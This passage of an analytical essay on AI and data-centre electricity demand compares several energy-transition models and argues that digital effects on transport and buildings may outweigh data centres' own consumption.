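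The argument against a sector limit is that officials would have to decide in advance how much AI is worth. If they guessed too low, they could block uses that save more energy than they consume. A French limit could also send computing to countries with dirtier electricity. A general cap like Daly's would not require officials to judge AI's worth, but poorer users would still need protection from being outbid. A limit on data centres seems most justified where grid capacity is scarce and other users can't easily wait, as in Dublin.

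### Cars and buildings matter more

AI could affect a low-energy future more through what people do with it than through the electricity it uses. Wilson, Krey and colleagues (2026) modelled both effects to 2050 in *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* and found that the risks from digital and AI applications in transport and buildings were about five times as large as those from data centres and other digital infrastructure.

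The scenarios start from the middle pathway and raise or lower energy use in each sector. In the "Enable" scenarios, digital tools support shared transport, efficient buildings and a flexible grid. In the "Undermine" scenarios, they make private travel and other energy-hungry activities cheaper and easier. The supplement, *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, gives examples from the most extreme versions. In 2050, energy use for road freight in central and eastern Europe is 17% above or below the middle pathway, and energy use for home cooling in part of Asia ranges from 12% above to 24% below.

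Together, these differences mean that the most harmful version needs about twice as much electricity in 2050 as the most helpful one. Wilson and colleagues found that digitalisation that supports climate goals could halve the investment energy systems need, to $35 trillion, and bring net-zero emissions forward to as early as 2047. Climate policy still had a larger effect on emissions than digital technology did.

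The biggest worry about cars is that people may stop using buses, walking and cycling if ride-hailing becomes cheap and easy. Charlie Wilson said in *Modelling the Digital*, an early 2026 Digital Futures interview, that self-driving cars could make this worse by becoming "our offices, social spaces, and private cinemas". He also said the biggest opportunity was digital platforms that help people get around cities without a car, so the same kind of technology could raise or lower energy use.

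Grubler's scenario depends on self-driving cars and cheap rides not driving up energy use. It cuts the energy used for passenger travel by about 60%, which saves roughly 40 EJ a year by 2050. If self-driving cars and cheap rides cancelled half of that saving, the world would need an extra 20 EJ a year, more than data centres would use at 5,000 TWh (18 EJ). A cap on data centres would not prevent this increase, but road charges, better public transport or a cap on all energy use could.

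The factor of five is uncertain because it depends on how far the researchers let each sector move in either direction. It also covers digital technology in general, and a basic ride-hailing app needs far less computing than a chatbot. The supplement has at least one obvious mistake. It puts the energy use of data centres and networks in western Europe at 79 to 347 EJ in 2050. The top figure is most of the world's final energy use today, so the unit should probably be terawatt-hours.

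The general finding still seems right, because transport and buildings use so much more energy than data centres that a small percentage change in either can outweigh a large change in computing. The finding also fits the modelling by He and colleagues, in which lower costs led American factories and freight companies to use more energy. Wilson and colleagues say that existing near-term assessments of AI's effects are too optimistic. In their supplement, they describe the IEA's collection of examples as biased towards industry case studies, with little attention to the extra demand that AI can create.

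These studies are not fully independent, because Charlie Wilson worked on the 2018 scenario, Fan's projections and the 2026 modelling. The 2026 modelling also uses Fan's data-centre figures, so an error in those figures would affect both studies.

### AI growth with a shrinking energy supply

Wijnhoven and Paccou's *Scenarios for AI electricity usage* (2025) comes closer to describing a forced decline. Paccou works for Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment to data centres and published a version of the research. Fan and colleagues summarise the paper's four scenarios, which are "sustainable AI", "limits to growth", "energy crunch" and "abundance without boundaries". All four cover only AI's electricity use, which starts at about 100 TWh in 2025.

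The researchers used system dynamics, the method behind *The Limits to Growth*. This method represents the world as linked stocks and flows that can speed up or slow each other down. In their "limits to growth" scenario, constraints slow AI's expansion, but the scenario doesn't reduce the energy available to the whole economy.

Across the four scenarios, AI uses 510 to 880 TWh in 2030 and 190 to 1,370 TWh in 2035. In at least one scenario, presumably the energy crunch, AI's electricity use must therefore fall by more than 60% in five years. Few published projections include such a fall. AI would still use nearly twice as much electricity as in 2025, but operators would have to switch off a large part of what they had built or replace it with much more efficient equipment.

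Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence in En-ROADS* describes a longer projection, made with the public online climate simulator En-ROADS. In the simulator's baseline, data centres use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. The 2026 figure looks too high, since Gartner estimates 565 TWh for that year. In 2100 data centres account for just over 3% of total energy use, which implies global use of roughly 750 EJ, three times the budget in Grubler's scenario.

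| Model | Total energy use | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Grubler and colleagues | Falls 40% by 2050 | No separate estimate |
| Millward-Hopkins and colleagues | A minimum of 149 EJ in 2050 | Basic devices and network access |
| Fan and colleagues | Not modelled | 1,800 to 5,000 TWh in 2050 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Varies with policy and digital technology | A separate sector, with no fixed energy budget |
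| Wijnhoven and Paccou | Not capped for the whole economy | 190 to 1,370 TWh in 2035 (AI only) |
| Climate Interactive (baseline) | Roughly 750 EJ in 2100 | Nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100 |

None of these models combines a fast-growing AI industry with a shrinking energy supply for the whole economy, and no other published model seems to have done so. The budget calculation above only adds one team's data-centre figures to another team's scenario. It can't show how high electricity prices would rise, who would lose power first, or how much demand for AI would fall as its customers became poorer.

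A model that could answer those questions would need to reduce the energy supply each year and let data centres compete with homes, farms and factories for what remained. It would also need to track the supply of replacement chips and include AI's own effects on energy use, which might ease the shortage or make it worse.
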